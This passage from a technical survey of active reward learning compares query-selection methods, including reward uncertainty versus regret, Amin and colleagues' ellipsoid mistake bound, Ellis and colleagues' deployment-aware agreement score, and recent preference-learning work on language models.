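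In this test, questions chosen using a measure of reward uncertainty were better than questions chosen using regret, even though regret was the standard for judging them. The test favoured the uncertainty measure in one respect, because the expert was the randomness-seeking kind that Villin and colleagues' method assumes.

The two methods also treat unsolvable mazes differently. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard them as uninformative, and their learner avoids them because no policy has much regret where no goal is reachable. Villin and colleagues' learner often picks them. If the expert wanders at random when it can't reach a goal, the learner can infer that all the ordinary cells are worth the same. Knowing this can reduce regret in other mazes, even though regret in the unsolvable maze was already low.

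Villin and colleagues prove a two-part bound for environments outside the available set. The first part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from directions in reward space that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations can't reduce it.

### Learning the reward after all

A designer who can't list the future environments has a reason to learn more about the reward than the apprentice currently needs. In the earlier pair of one-step choices, Reward-EIG selected the query about whether a safe action was better than a dangerous one by 1 or by 4. Regret-based measures ignored this difference, but it could matter in a new environment.

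Now suppose a blocked road lowers the reward of the safe action by 2. If the original difference was 1, the dangerous action is now better by 1, but if it was 4, the safe action is still better by 2. The apprentice stays with the safe action, which is better on average, and has an expected regret of 0.5. With β = 1, about 20 demonstrations of the original choice would usually have shown which difference was correct, so a question that looked like a waste in the original environment would have been useful when the environment changed.

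This doesn't help with the locked door, where the learner needs another environment or another kind of question, such as how the user would rate the unseen corridor.

Amin and colleagues prove that certainty about behaviour in every possible task implies certainty about the reward, apart from the added constant. If an agent can no longer make a mistake larger than ε, whatever the environment and the task reward, its estimate of every state's reward must be within ε of the truth, up to that constant.

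An agent doesn't have to reach that point before it starts work. In their main setting, tasks arrive in any order, and a person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the agent's policy loses more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of plausible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out about half of the ellipsoid, and the agent encloses what remains in a new, smaller one. With d unknown reward weights, the number of mistakes is at most

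2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε),

which is about 1,065 for ten weights and ε = 0.1. If the same task keeps coming back, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never needs to learn the rest of the reward.

The bound holds however long the agent works and whatever sequence of tasks it faces. But it limits the number of mistakes, not their severity, and a person has to catch each one. The approach therefore suits an agent whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice, but not a surgical robot.

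### Choosing what counts as the same behaviour

Ellis and colleagues let the designer build the place of deployment into the score for each question. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when rewards w and w′ are equivalent for the purpose at hand. The learner then asks the question Q with the highest value of

Σ E[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers q, and w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior. This is the average agreement the learner expects between two rewards drawn after the answer. Bayes' rule puts the probability of the answer into the denominator twice, once for each reward, and weighting by how likely the answer is cancels one of them.

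Suppose a user either likes or dislikes fast movement, and likes or dislikes a robot pausing in doorways, with all four combinations equally likely. She answers correctly 80% of the time about speed and 90% of the time about pausing. Asking about pausing provides 0.53 bits of information about the reward, and asking about speed provides 0.28. But the robot will work in a home without internal doorways, so the designer sets f to 1 when two rewards agree about speed and to 0 otherwise. Asking about speed raises the expected agreement from 0.5 to 0.68, while asking about pausing leaves it at 0.5.

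Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f:

- **Predicted answers.** Two rewards agree if a person with one of them would probably give the answers that the other predicts, on a set of questions from the place of deployment.
- **EPIC distance.** This compares two rewards after removing potential-based shaping.
- **Rankings.** This turns each reward into Boltzmann probabilities for a list of trajectories and measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

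None of them requires planning under each sampled reward. A designer willing to do that planning could set f to minus the regret of acting on w in the deployment environment when w′ is the true reward. The learner would then minimise the expected regret of an apprentice that acts on a reward drawn at random from the posterior.

The first test used artificial trajectories with 15 features. In the source domain, all the features followed a standard normal distribution. In the target domain, ten of them were always close to 1 or −1. Across 50 random true rewards, scoring questions by predicted answers or by rankings beat information gain on both standards, and each method did best on its own standard.

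In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient. The questions showed a Sawyer arm, but the learned reward was for a different make, a Jaco. Across 100 runs, all three versions beat information gain on all three standards.

Simulated users answered all the questions in these tests, and their answers matched their true reward about 95% of the time. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the designer told it about the target domain and information gain could not use that knowledge. A fairer comparison would have used information gain about the user's answers in the target domain. The results therefore show that knowing where the reward will be used helps, but not how much of the improvement comes from this particular formula.

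The method also depends on the available questions. At the locked junction, f could compare the best actions under two rewards once the door is open. But if every question shows only the left corridor, all the questions get the same score, and the robot learns nothing about the right corridor.

Some recent work on language models also considers the resulting policy when choosing which responses to compare. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) weights information about the reward by its relevance to the policy, and adjusts for nuisance parameters that also affect the judges' answers. Its main evaluation measure is estimated policy regret, with a reward fitted only to human feedback as the reference.

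*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) selects comparisons where the model's policy is uncertain, then filters them by the difference in reward between the responses. This method rarely improves much on random selection with the same budget. The model generates the candidate responses itself, so even a random pair may be relevant to how it behaves.
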